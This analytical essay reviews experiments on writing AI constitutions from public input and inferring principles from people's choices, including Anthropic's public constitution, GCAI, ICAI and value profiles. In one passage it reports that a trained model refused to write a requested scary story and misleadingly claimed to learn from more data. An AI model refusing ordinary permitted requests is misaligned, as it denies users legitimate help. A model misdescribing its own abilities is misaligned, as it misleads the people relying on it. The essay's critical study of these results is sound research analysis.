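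Anthropic also trained both models on the same set of harmful prompts, which it says was "likely a mistake". Many of the public's principles have little to do with such prompts. If a user asks for help with a scam, the principles "Choose the response that is most creative" and the one about accessibility for people with disabilities are of little use for choosing between two refusals, so the grader's choice may be close to arbitrary. Prompts suited to the public constitution would have given its distinctive principles more of a chance to affect the model.

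Huang and colleagues trained the two models on different constitutions and kept everything else the same, including the initial training data, the human feedback, the settings, the number of training steps and the random seed. They call the models the Public model and the Standard model. Both are the size of Claude Instant, a smaller commercial model of the time, and they used Claude Instant 1.2 to check that the training had worked.

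### Similar scores and a difference in bias

The two models performed about equally on tests of general ability. On MMLU, a test of knowledge and language understanding, the Public model scored 72.3 percent and the Standard model 72.4. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Public model scored 85.6 percent and the Standard model 85.2. These results are useful because a developer might worry that rules written by the public would damage a model's abilities, but they don't measure whether either model had better values.

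The clearest difference was on BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer. The Public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions, with the largest improvements on disability and physical appearance. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 legal paper, describes the Public model's performance as "equivalent, or even superior", and "superior" is presumably based on this result. Anthropic calls the difference clear but small.

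Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's emphasis on accessibility explains the result for disability. That may be right, but the improvement was also large for physical appearance, which no public principle mentions. Several public principles favour impartiality, and one discourages giving information without high confidence. These principles could explain both results, because a model that learned to avoid guessing would look less biased on questions where any guess reveals a stereotype.

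Nine out of nine is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because all nine scores come from one pair of training runs. The same random seed gives both runs the same start, but they diverge once the grader's picks differ. Training each model a few more times with different seeds would show how much the bias scores vary by chance.

Although the Public model was trained on the public's rules, its opinions were less like the public's. On OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of real Americans, it was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the Public model declining more often to give an opinion, which survey respondents rarely do. This explanation makes sense, because someone can have strong views on abortion and still want a chatbot to keep out of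 it. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the model ignored what participants asked for, and similarity to people's opinions is a poor test of whether a model follows their values.

### A 22-point gap with three labels

Paid raters in the US also talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred at each turn, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. Huang and colleagues turned the choices into Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players, which is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units. For helpfulness, the Public model scored 6 and the Standard model 8, which is effectively a tie. On the other measure, the Public model scored 0 and the Standard model 22. A gap of 22 points corresponds to a win rate of

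1 / (1 + 10^(−22/400)) ≈ 0.53

So raters would choose the Standard model about 53 times out of 100. With only the 500 direct comparisons, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 4.4 points either way, so a 3-point lead could easily be due to chance. The comparisons with Claude Instant narrow that margin a little. Huang and colleagues call the gap "only just" statistically significant, but Anthropic's earlier post reported no significant differences.

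It isn't certain which model came out ahead. Huang and colleagues label the score "Harmfulness" in their table but "harmlessness" in the text, and conclude from it that people found the Standard model slightly more helpful. The score probably measures harmlessness, because that is what they say they set out to measure. In that case, raters very slightly preferred the Standard model on safety, which would fit its constitution's repeated emphasis on avoiding harm. If the table's label is correct, they very slightly preferred the other model on safety.

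### What the models wrote

Huang and colleagues had no measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. As a partial substitute, two of them read both constitutions and wrote prompts that they expected to produce different answers. Some of the prompts did. For example, the Public model explained why the moon landing wasn't faked, while the Standard model declined to take a view. This fits the public's preference for facts and objectivity.

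Other examples are less convincing. The researchers asked the Public model if it agreed with the principle about giving information only with high confidence, and they counted its reply as agreement. The reply first agrees that accuracy should be a high priority, but then objects that withholding or qualifying uncertain information "could limit transparency", which is an argument against the principle. The principle also began as one of the researchers' own example statements. In any case, a model can endorse a rule when asked about it and ignore it otherwise.

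When asked if it could learn new things, the Public model replied "Absolutely!" and said it got smarter as it received more data. The Standard model said that it couldn't learn or improve over time. Huang and colleagues connect the Public model's answer with a principle favouring responses that show learning from mistakes. If they are right, that principle led the model to make a misleading claim about itself. Another public principle calls for responses to be as truthful as possible, but nobody had told the model which of the two should take priority.

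The Public model also refused to write a scary story about death, apparently because of the principle "Choose the response that is least scary." Whoever proposed that rule was probably thinking of threats or disturbing behaviour, not of a user who wants a ghost story. Advocates of structured values could fairly cite this as an example of how plain-text principles can be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues suggest reducing the ambiguity by collecting principles in a more structured form, with templates or levels of detail. But a single refusal is only an illustration, and preference data might have prevented it too, because a rater would probably have preferred a good ghost story to a refusal.

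### What the design isolates

Because only the constitution changed, any systematic difference between the models must come from it. This supports the claim that replacing the principles can change a model's behaviour without reducing its abilities. But the two constitutions differ in more than the values they contain. The public's version is longer and less repetitive, and more than half of its principles encourage good behaviour, while Anthropic's version mostly discourages bad behaviour.

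The last of these differences may have made the Public model's constitution harder to learn from, for reasons unrelated to the values in it. Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, had a language model choose between pairs of responses using 185 principles, some of them based on statements from the public vote, and compared its choices with people's choices. Positively worded principles matched people's choices better than negatively worded ones. After training, however, models followed negative principles well but positive ones poorly. Someone could separate the effects of wording and values by rewriting both constitutions in the same style and training again.

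Kyrychenko and colleagues also selected 15 principles from a constitution of 58 and found that a model trained on the shorter list still did well on safety tests and kept its reasoning and mathematical ability. If removing nearly three quarters of a constitution has so little effect on standard tests, it is less surprising that two constitutions that share about half their ideas produced similar scores. The tests may not be sensitive to most of what a constitution contains.

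The design can't show whether written principles guide a model better than preference data, because both models had principles and both had the same human feedback. The researchers could have trained a third model on the choices of people like the 1,002 participants, asking them to pick the better answer in each pair that the grader judged. Comparing that model with the Public model would show whether a public guides a model better by writing principles for a grader or by judging the answers itself. Testing structured values would require a fourth model whose grader used values cards.

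### Public input since then

Later work has improved individual steps of the process without running that comparison. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) criticise principles such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" because, in Constitutional AI, they let the grader model rather than the public decide which qualities are good. They also think the public shouldn't have to predict which behaviour leads to good outcomes, so in their process the public sets objectives and experts write specific rules for achieving them.

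For three kinds of mental health question, GPT-4 drafted objectives from a discussion among about 300 Americans, seven mental health experts refined them, and about 300 more Americans voted on them. Support for the final sets was between 96 and 98 percent. The process partly guarantees high support, because it drops any objective with 75 percent support or less, and because it is hard to oppose a good outcome for someone in distress when nobody has said what trade-offs achieving it would involve.

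The experts then helped produce 9 to 27 rules for each kind of question, and judged how much each rule would help or hurt the objectives. A language model scores an answer from −1 to 1 on each rule, and the overall score is an average weighted by the experts' judgments. For example, if an answer fully follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and breaks one with a weight of 0.2, it scores (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5. Across 65 answers, the overall scores had a correlation of 0.84 with experts' ratings of how well the answers served the objectives. With so few answers, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.75 to 0.90, though even 0.75 would be respectable.

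This checks whether the automatic scoring reflects the values it is supposed to, which Huang and colleagues didn't test. But Konya and colleagues trained no model on the scores. They also didn't test whether the language model would have done as well by reading the objectives directly, or whether a reward model trained on the experts' preferences would have matched it. So it isn't clear that the rules were necessary.

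Most of the more recent proposals have not involved training models either. Beltoft and colleagues want countries that build their own models to keep revising a constitution with the public's help. They tested the revision process in a simulation and left the training runs to future work. In surveys for *Beyond Preferences* (2026), 101 people judged constitutions or single principles, but were not asked about the behaviour of models trained on them.

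In the closest thing to a follow-up, *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained models on preference data and used the public constitution to test them. They trained versions of Meta's Llama with DPO on different selections of raters from PRISM, a dataset that records people's ratings of model responses along with their demographic details. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each of the 75 public principles and ranked the models' answers by how well they met the principle.

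With the largest model, training on a panel of 145 raters chosen to match US demographics beat training on all 1,394 raters in 61.8 percent of comparisons. Training on all the raters but giving more weight to those most likely to be on such a panel won only 52 percent. Sana and colleagues conclude that representative raters bring a model closer to the values of a representative public.

The gap between those two figures calls for caution. Sana and colleagues prove that their weighting scheme has the same training objective as the panel method averaged over many possible panels. If representativeness explained the results, the two should perform similarly. They drew only one panel, and it may have been a lucky draw. The model trained on it also went through its data about 20 times, compared with twice for the full dataset, although the ranking held in a check with shorter training. Only 56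 of the 145 panel members were in the US, yet their model beat one trained on a subset of PRISM meant to represent Americans.

Still, the study shows that the choice of raters can change how well a model meets written principles it never saw in training. It also makes the missing comparison fairly easy to run. Someone could train the same Llama model on the 75 principles for the same number of steps and enter it in the same ranking. That model would have an advantage because the test comes from its own constitution, so the comparison would also need questions that neither side had supplied and human judges instead of GPT-5.2.

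## Principles drawn from people's reasons against principles drawn from their choices

*Beyond Preferences*, by Bell and colleagues at Duke University, comes closer to testing written values against preference data, because one of its two constitutions was inferred entirely from people's choices between answers. Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) produced that constitution by looking for principles that would explain the choices. The researchers' own method, Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), also uses the reasons people wrote for their choices, along with general statements about how AI should behave.

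About 80 percent of survey participants preferred the GCAI constitution. But when other participants rated the principles one at a time, GCAI's did no better than ICAI's.

### Guessing the reason or reading it

Both methods start with comparisons from HelpSteer2, an open dataset from Nvidia. In one comparison, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers ask what the user means, and the annotator slightly prefers the longer one. The annotator wrote that the shorter answer came across as snarky and dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase in English. Someone who saw only the choice might conclude instead that the annotator likes detail.

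ICAI can only infer the principles behind people's choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) defines the task as finding at most n principles that let a language model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible. A language model proposes principles that could explain each choice, and the method then merges similar proposals and keeps those that best predict the choices. In a later version, described in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), a model rewrites principles that often predict wrongly, for example by adding exceptions.

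GCAI draws half of its principles from the annotators' reasons and half from PRISM, whose participants described in their own words how an AI should behave on any task.

| Step | ICAI | GCAI, from reasons | GCAI, from general statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | HelpSteer2 comparisons | The same comparisons, plus written reasons | PRISM participants' descriptions of good AI behaviour |
| Candidates | A model guesses why the chosen answer won | A model turns each reason into a general principle | A model splits each description into separate principles |
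| Grouping | 622 groups, a number set in advance | Groups formed by similarity of meaning | Groups formed so that different sets of values stay represented |
| One principle per group | Picked at random | A summary of the five most central candidates | The most central candidate |
| Selection | The best predictors of the choices | The best predictors, with a penalty for rarely relevant ones | Principles from the groups with the least internal spread |
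| Number kept | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The penalty for rarely relevant principles comes from the scoring formula:

score = correct predictions / (relevant comparisons + 9)

A principle that applies to 200 comparisons and predicts 150 of them correctly scores 150/209, or 0.72. One that applies to 10 and predicts 9 correctly scores 9/19, or 0.47. This sensibly stops a principle from winning on a handful of lucky predictions, but it also puts principles about rare, serious situations at a disadvantage, which is presumably one reason to add the general statements.

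GCAI used more data than ICAI, although Bell and colleagues say they used the same data for both methods. Both used the HelpSteer2 comparisons, but only GCAI used the written reasons in HelpSteer2 and material from PRISM. The written reasons average 483 characters, according to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes HelpSteer2's successor. In processing the data, GCAI summarised several candidates where ICAI picked one at random, and it used a larger language model for the PRISM material.

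Still, the design removes a large confound that affected the moral graph study. Both methods here produce ten written principles, and the people judging them had no part in making either list. If they prefer one list, the cause must lie in what went into it or how the researchers processed it. (Neither list is a structured value representation, since nothing in either method says what a value consists of.)

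### Whole lists and single principles

The researchers recruited 101 US adults through Prolific and randomly assigned them to one of two surveys. In the first, 51 people saw both constitutions side by side. They said which they preferred for their own use and which for governing AI behaviour for the US population, and explained both answers. They also judged which constitution was better on moral grounding, consensus (whether a diverse community could reasonably accept it) and coherence (whether its principles could coexist without contradiction).

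| Question | Chose GCAI | Chose ICAI | Neither | Published GCAI win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 41 | 10 | 0 | 80% |
| Governing AI | 40 | 10 | 1 | 80% |
| Moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 | 96% |
| Coherence | 25 | 9 | 16 | 74% |
| Consensus | 25 | 10 | 16 | 71% |

The published win rates leave out people who chose neither. Including them hardly changes the results for the two overall preferences, but for coherence and consensus, only about half of the participants favoured GCAI. The sample is also small. The 95 percent confidence interval for personal preference runs from about 68 to 89 percent, so GCAI clearly won, but the margin is uncertain.

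In the second survey, 50 people each saw six principles one at a time, three from each list. They rated on a five-point scale how much they personally agreed with each principle and how appropriate it would be for governing AI. They then rated it on seven dimensions: moral grounding, fairness, generality, clarity, feasibility, constancy (whether it would stay relevant over time) and faithfulness (whether it would be hard to twist against its original intent).

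GCAI's advantage disappeared. Average personal agreement was 4.57 for ICAI's principles and 4.44 for GCAI's, and for governing AI the averages were 4.44 and 4.39. ICAI also led on all seven dimensions, usually by too little to matter. Bell and colleagues report no significant difference on six of the seven, but their own figures support only five, because the intervals for ICAI's lead on fairness (0.25 ± 0.18 points) and faithfulness (0.18 ± 0.17) both exclude zero. The faithfulness interval only just does so, and with so many measures one such result could easily be chance.

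For personal agreement, the interval for GCAI's lead runs from about −0.31 to +0.04, so any advantage on that scale is likely to be very small. A small sample therefore does not explain the missing advantage.

### What could explain the difference

Bell and colleagues conclude that how principles combine affects whether people approve of a constitution. They may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the ICAI list is repetitive and omits honesty, harm and bias. Four of its ten principles are about detail or elaboration, and two are about clear structure. Each is reasonable on its own, and someone who sees only "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer" has no reason to mark it down for resembling three others and wouldn't notice what the list omits. Both problems are obvious when the list is next to one that covers those subjects.

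Participants' explanations fit this. The most common theme was factuality, mentioned in 19 of the 51 explanations of personal preference and 18 of those about governing AI. One participant, worried about misinformation, pointed out that only the GCAI constitution addressed it. The researchers also say that all 70 explanations that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured GCAI. It's unclear where the 70 comes from, because their own counts for those three themes cover at most 48 explanations, but the explanations that mentioned them clearly favoured GCAI. In 10 of the 20 responses that favoured ICAI, participants expected it to produce more direct answers, and in 5 they found the list itself shorter or easier to interpret.

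The principle about factual accuracy came only tenth out of 20 when people rated principles singly, which the researchers find notable given how often it decided the choice between lists. The ranking means little, though, because the scores were so close. The principle averaged 4.29 across all the questions, give or take 0.40, and the top principle averaged 4.58. Nearly every principle scored above 4, so the ratings show that people think each one is a good idea but don't show which they would miss most.

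The two surveys also asked different kinds of question. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found a similar inconsistency in people's judgments of model answers. Annotators who scored answers one at a time mostly explained why each was good, while those who ranked two answers explained how they differed. If people judge principles in the same way, we should roughly expect them to prefer one list to another while showing no preference between the items, even if combining principles has no special effect.

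Writing style may have contributed. The GCAI list has 111 words and the ICAI list has 63, and several GCAI principles state a purpose, such as helping the user complete a task. A fuller list may seem more carefully considered. But few participants mentioned comprehensiveness, and some preferred ICAI because it was concise, so length probably wasn't the main cause.

The effect of item order within each constitution is harder to rule out. The researchers randomised which constitution came first and told participants that the order of items within each didn't matter. But on the survey form, the GCAI list opens with a principle about impartiality and ethical standards, while the ICAI list opens with one about answering the question clearly. Anyone who skimmed the lists would have had a strong first impression of which was more moral, and the moral grounding result was the most lopsided. Shuffling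 the items for each participant would have addressed this.

Some ratings of single principles are also odd. "Act impartially and without bias, upholding ethical standards in its behavior" averaged 3.79 for fairness, lower than the 4.80 for "Directly answer the user's specific request". It averaged 3.53 for moral grounding, while a principle that favours natural expression over rigid structure averaged 4.64. Each average comes from only about 15 people, but chance would not usually produce gaps of a full point. Participants may not have understood the dimensions.

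Another possibility is that some scores are attached to the wrong principles. An appendix assigns six of the 20 principles to the constitution they don't appear in. The published averages for the two constitutions match the correct assignment, so this error alone didn't cause the near-tie. But if the scores themselves were mixed up, the two constitutions would look more alike than they are, which would partly explain the puzzle. The raw responses should show whether that happened.

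### Where the winning principles came from

If coverage explains the result, it matters which of GCAI's sources supplied that coverage. Bell and colleagues don't label the principles by source, but the wording strongly suggests where each came from. Five read like responses to particular tasks: give step-by-step instructions, imitate the requested style, tell users about their options, prefer natural expression, and represent the unique qualities of a subject. The other five read like general statements about AI: be factual, be impartial, be friendly, be knowledgeable, and avoid false or harmful information. If the first five came from annotators' reasons and the other five from PRISM, then PRISM supplied nearly everything participants praised, and the annotators' reasons contributed little to GCAI's win.

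The researchers' keyword counts show the same pattern. Words about fairness appear in 11.5 percent of the PRISM statements and 0.7 percent of the HelpSteer2 reasons. The figures are 10.7 and 2.5 percent for safety, and 25.5 and 3.6 percent for tone. Such counts depend heavily on the word list. Bell and colleagues find factuality in a quarter of the HelpSteer2 reasons. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, with its own word list, links almost half of the newer dataset's much shorter reasons to correctness, and an even larger share of HelpSteer2's. But the fairness gap is too wide for any plausible word list to close.

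The gap has little to do with what the annotators care about. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that Nvidia required annotators to rank answers by how well they followed instructions, then by correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. The dataset also excluded unsafe content. *What's In My Human Feedback?* distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. HelpSteer2 can't measure whether people want a model to refuse a dangerous request, because it contains no such requests. Its written reasons also partly explain how paid workers applied Nvidia's rules. PRISM, by contrast, asked participants what they themselves wanted from AI.

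A test of reasons against choices would therefore leave out PRISM, process the same HelpSteer2 comparisons in the same way with and without the written reasons, and show people the two resulting lists of principles. A third list made only from PRISM would show how much of GCAI's win came from the general statements.

### Two models trained on the lists

Bell and colleagues also trained a model on each constitution, starting from Mistral-7B, a small open model that had not been tuned as an assistant. They followed the two stages of Constitutional AI but used DPO for the second. The prompts, 2,000 for the first stage and 4,000 for the second, came from ALERT, a collection designed to provoke unsafe answers. In the first stage, an already tuned version of Mistral wrote and revised the answers. In the second, GPT-4.1-mini graded answers, producing about 3,975 comparisons per constitution.

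The two models performed almost identically on standard tests. The GCAI model scored 62.4 percent on MMLU and the ICAI model 62.1. They were about equally biased on BBQ, the stereotype test on which the public constitution had done better than Anthropic's. When a question gave too little information to answer, both models correctly said so less than 8 percent of the time, so instructing a model to act impartially evidently did little to stop it guessing.

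The differences appeared when the researchers themselves read and labelled 100 of each model's answers to prompts from ALERT. They marked 11 percent of the GCAI model's answers as containing harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37 percent of the ICAI model's. They marked 75 percent of the GCAI model's answers as attempting to reduce harm or redirect the user, compared with 37 percent of the ICAI model's.

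Gaps this large on these prompts are unlikely to be due to chance, although each figure comes from a single trained model. But the labels are questionable. When asked for a fake news article about Samsung, the ICAI model wrote about a rumour of a waterproof phone and repeatedly told readers that the rumour was false. The researchers labelled this both as misinformation and as a harmful or violent suggestion, and the second label is hard to defend. In another printed example, the two models gave identical answers to a request for a story to ruin an actress's reputation.

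Even if the labels are right, the training setup favoured GCAI. Every training prompt was meant to provoke something unsafe, and the ICAI list has no principle about safety. If GPT-4.1-mini judges two answers to a dangerous request by which is more detailed and better explained, it may well pick the more dangerous one. The result shows that leaving safety out of a constitution can make a model less safe, but this has little to do with whether the principles came from people's reasons or their choices.

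It also doesn't show that a constitution guides a model better than preference data does. The ICAI list is a language model's ten-line summary of the HelpSteer2 choices, and a summary can leave out a lot. Correctness was the annotators' second priority, but it doesn't appear in the ICAI list, possibly because a model inferring why an answer won can easily detect that it was longer or better organised but may miss a factual error in the other answer. A reward model trained directly on the choices can learn from correctness without having to put it into words. People who preferred GCAI to ICAI may therefore have been rejecting a poor summary of preference data, and the choices themselves might still have trained a good model.

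Bell and colleagues could have tested this by also training Mistral directly on the HelpSteer2 choices. That model would probably do badly on ALERT, because its training data would contain no unsafe requests. A fair comparison would therefore need to test the models on ordinary questions too, or use preference data that includes unsafe requests.

### Do written reasons add anything?

Wang and colleagues tested the HelpSteer2 reasons more directly. They trained versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to judge which of two answers was better. Some versions learned to write an annotator's reason before giving a verdict, and one learned to give only the verdict. On RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the right answer from a pair, the verdict-only judge scored 90.0 percent and the best judge trained on full reasons scored 88.1. A conventional reward model trained on the same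 choices scored at least 91.5.

This result counts against the view that reasons are simply extra information, and it contrasts with the gains reported from adding rationales to preference pairs in other training setups. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model can work out why one answer is better more effectively on its own than by imitating people's explanations. But most of the loss came from questions about mathematics and code, where the judge with reasons scored 84.9 percent and the judge without them 90.9. On hard choices between general answers, which are closest to what the annotators had been explaining, the judge with reasons scored slightly higher, at 82.2 percent compared with 80.0. The dataset is also small, at about 6,600 tasks, and annotators had little guidance on the form their reasons should take. The researchers say that more structured reasons might give a different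 result.

A deeper worry is that the reasons people give may not be the real reasons for their choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the page that asked for the explanation secretly showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. Participants failed to report the swap 91 percent of the time, and the explanations they then wrote were indistinguishable from their genuine ones in length and timing. One participant had picked an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. When shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

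If people can explain choices they never made, their explanations of real choices may be partly invented too. This may not fully apply to HelpSteer2, because the experiment's explanation page showed only one answer, whereas HelpSteer2's written reasons usually compare two. Some participants who hadn't reported the swap also gave explanations that matched their original choice. The finding gives little support for relying on choices alone, since people who don't notice that their choice has been reversed may not have held it very firmly.

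How much this matters depends on what the reasons are for. An invented reason is wrong if the aim is to recover what caused the annotator to reject the "flurk" answer. But it can still be a good one if the aim is to find principles that people would want a model to follow, provided they stand by it on reflection. Bell and colleagues regard their constitutions as candidates for people to discuss and ratify, which suits the second aim. However, the people who judged the GCAI list were not the annotators whose reasons went into it, so the survey can't show whether those annotators would recognise its principles as their own.

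## Written values as predictors of people's choices, and the choice of a fair baseline

The ICAI list that lost to GCAI may have been a poor summary of preference data, which raises the question of how much information any written summary keeps. Researchers can measure this by using the summary to predict choices it wasn't based on. If a description of someone's values predicts their further choices as well as their past choices do, little useful information was lost in writing it.

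Three papers have tried versions of this. In all of them, a language model inferred the written values from people's choices or ratings, and nobody interviewed those people. The papers can therefore show what information from the choices or ratings is kept in the written values, but not what people would have added if asked.

### Five principles from 65 pairs

*Inverse Constitutional AI* has a language model propose principles that could explain people's choices between pairs of answers, then keeps the principles that best predict those choices. For each pair, a language model picks the answer a principle favours, or marks the principle as not relevant. The method drops principles that are relevant to less than a tenth of the pairs and ranks the rest by the number of choices they predict correctly minus the number they predict incorrectly. A principle that is relevant to 40 pairs and predicts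 26 of the choices correctly scores 12. The top few principles, usually five, become the constitution.

To test a constitution, a language model reads it with a new pair of answers and predicts which one people chose. The main test used AlpacaEval, a dataset in which four people judged each pair. The researchers wrote constitutions from 65 pairs and tested them on another 65. GPT-4o predicted 68.5 percent of the choices with a constitution, and 72.6 percent when it was only told to pick the better answer. The researchers hadn't expected an improvement, because GPT-4o's training had probably taught it very similar preferences. For the same reason, we can learn almost nothing from the 68.5 percent about how much information the principles contain.

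They also fine-tuned PairRM, a small reward model, on the same pairs, and it scored 69.2 percent. That figure comes from a single set of 65 test pairs and has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the constitution and the reward model effectively tied.

The researchers then reversed every label, so that the constitution had to convey preferences that differed from GPT-4o's defaults. GPT-4o correctly predicted 26.9 percent of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66.4 percent with one. The fine-tuned reward model predicted 38.5 percent, which is worse than guessing.

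This result is weaker evidence for written principles than it appears, because the reward model had little chance of doing well. It has 400 million parameters, and it had already learned the usual preferences from a much larger dataset. The researchers set aside 10 of the 65 pairs to choose the best version, which left about 55 to undo that training. Those pairs contained the information needed to predict the reversed labels, but fine-tuning failed to extract it. Before any tuning, the same model had predicted 64.6 percent of the ordinary labels, so multiplying its scores by −1 would have predicted about 65 percent of the reversed ones, almost as many as the constitution did.

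Reversing GPT-4o's own verdicts would have scored higher still, at 72.3 percent. The researchers suspect that a few contrary principles can bring out an "opposite persona" in the model, so that it also reverses its judgment on pairs the principles don't cover. If so, much of what the constitution conveyed was that these labels favour worse answers.

An artificial dataset of 30 pairs gives better evidence that principles can capture specific preferences. The choices followed three arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. GPT-3.5-Turbo predicted 37.8 percent of them without a constitution and 86.7 percent with one. However, the researchers tested the constitution on the same pairs they had used to write it, and the reward model scored 100 percent when tested the same way.

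The paper presents constitutions mainly as a way to inspect preference data, and acknowledges that a reward model trained on far more pairs might predict people's choices better.

### How much of the accuracy belongs to the judge

A list of principles doesn't determine which one takes priority when they conflict. In ICAI, that depends on the language model that reads the list. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, published in June 2026, tests how much this matters. The researchers ran ICAI with six language models on three datasets (AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena), kept 30 principles each time, and turned the same principles into predictions in several ways.

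They did the same with ICAI+, the later version that rewrites principles. ICAI+ first tests each candidate principle on a small sample, then discards the weakest and rewrites only the middling ones. One original list for AlpacaEval includes "Select the response that includes more specific hashtags." The improved list has broader principles with exceptions, such as one that favours specifics about features unless the user asks for brevity.

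| How the principles become a prediction | ICAI | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the whole list and decides | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Each relevant principle gets one vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate relevant principle decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| A single decision tree learns how to combine the votes | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| A large set of small trees learns how to combine them | 61.3% | 64.6% |

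These are average accuracies on held-out choices, where guessing would score 50 percent. The language model judge gained one point from ICAI+, and the paper's detailed results show that nearly all of it came from AlpacaEval, which has only 128 test pairs. On the other two datasets, the judge did about as well with the old principles. Simple voting gained about four points, with improvements on all three datasets. So rewriting mostly helped the method that relied only on the principles, presumably because the judge had already been filling gaps in the original lists with its own judgment.

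ICAI+ left other problems unsolved. The judge and the simple vote picked the same answer 73 percent of the time with the original principles and 78 percent with the improved ones. They would agree 50 percent of the time by chance, so 78 percent is only a little over halfway from chance to full agreement. Different language models also applied the same principle differently. When two models agreed that an original principle was relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72 percent of the time, compared with 80.5 percent for one model run twice. Rewriting the principles raised agreement between models to only 73 percent.

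Lists with very different content can also predict about equally well. From the same PRISM choices, one model produced principles about understanding the user's concern and the context of relationships, while another produced principles about inviting elaboration and giving "practical cashflow management advice". The first list predicted 65.7 percent of held-out choices and the second 66.0 percent. They can't both be the correct account of what PRISM's participants value, and their accuracy is too similar to choose between them.

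The study also didn't test a judge without a constitution, so it can't show how much of the 65.5 percent came from the principles. In the closest comparison, GPT-4o predicted 68.0 percent of AlpacaEval choices with ICAI+ principles, compared with 72.6 percent without principles in the earlier paper. The prompts and test pairs differed, so this doesn't show that the principles made the predictions worse, but it offers little evidence that they helped.

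### Past ratings, written profiles and demographics

A constitution for a whole dataset can't describe how its raters differ. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate description for each person and compares it with that person's past ratings and with their demographic details.

The researchers randomly divided each rater's judgments into two parts. A language model, the encoder, read one part and listed the values and beliefs the rater might hold, with permission to speculate. A second model, the decoder, then predicted the other part. The researchers trained one decoder to predict from the written profile, one from the raw past ratings, one from demographics and one with no information about the rater. All four started from the same nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, were trained on half of the raters and were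 tested on the other half. This is a much fairer comparison than GPT-4o against PairRM.

The table shows the share of ratings each decoder predicted correctly on three of the datasets, with profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Dataset | No information | Demographics | Written profile | Past ratings | Information kept by profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (survey opinions) | 52.0% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 62.3% | 74% |
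| Hate speech | 70.5% | 70.7% | 74.8% | 76.3% | 76% |
| DICES (toxic conversations) | 71.8% | 71.6% | 75.7% | 77.0% | 71% |

The last column is the source of the paper's headline claim, that profiles keep over 70 percent of the usable information in past ratings. It measures something other than accuracy. The decoders incur the same logarithmic penalty as a reward model in training, and usable information is the amount by which knowing something about the rater lowers the average penalty. On OpinionQA, the penalty was 0.987 with no information, 0.870 with the profile and 0.829 with past ratings, so the share kept was

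(0.987 − 0.870) / (0.987 − 0.829) = 0.117 / 0.158 ≈ 0.74

The claim holds for all four of the paper's large datasets, but only when Gemini writes the profiles. When the nine-billion-parameter Gemma wrote them, the share was 43 percent on OpinionQA and 18 percent on hate speech. On DICES it was below zero, so the profiles made predictions worse than knowing nothing about the rater. The 70 percent figure therefore depends on the model that writes the profiles, and a better model might raise it.

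The figure also depends on what counts as 100 percent. The past-ratings decoder saw at most 32 ratings per person on OpinionQA and 16 on DICES. According to the paper's methods section, the encoder read every rating set aside for it, and DICES raters gave about 400 each on average. The main text suggests instead that the encoder and decoder had the same ratings. If the methods section is right, a DICES profile based on perhaps hundreds of ratings predicted less well than 16 raw ratings did. On OpinionQA, a profile predicted about as well as eight raw ratings, and on the other two datasets, about as well as four to eight.

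Demographics did better than profiles on OpinionQA, mainly because political ideology predicts answers to political questions. Demographics were nearly useless on hate speech and toxicity. This supports the idea that people's values predict their choices better than the groups they belong to, at least outside politics.

Sorensen and colleagues also tried replacing individual profiles with eight shared ones, giving each rater the one that best fitted their past ratings. On DICES, the shared profiles kept 93 percent of the information, compared with 71 percent for individual profiles. On hate speech, they kept only 46 percent, much less than individual profiles did. The DICES result may mean that Gemini often misjudged individuals and that checking a description against someone's ratings corrects the mistakes. But with only eight texts, the decoder could also have learned how each group rates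 and used the text only as a label for the group.

These experiments don't directly test structured values. The profiles are free-form lists, and some entries, such as "Inconsistency in application of criteria" in one DICES profile, aren't values. The large datasets cover opinions, offensive language and moral judgments, not choices between a chatbot's answers. PRISM contains such choices, but only about six per person, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that their results for it are noisy. They also leave to future work whether people feel that their profiles represent them.

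### When the formula is at fault

Past ratings were a strong baseline in that study partly because the decoder took them directly as input. An ordinary reward model must first fit the data to the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each answer one score, and this step can lose information.

Suppose raters fall into three groups of equal size. The first ranks three answers A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of all raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The formula fits best when it gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50 percent for every pair. Someone who remembered only the majority choice for each pair would be right 67 percent of the time, and someone who also knew each rater's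 group would always be right. A researcher who looked only at the reward model would conclude that the choices were random.

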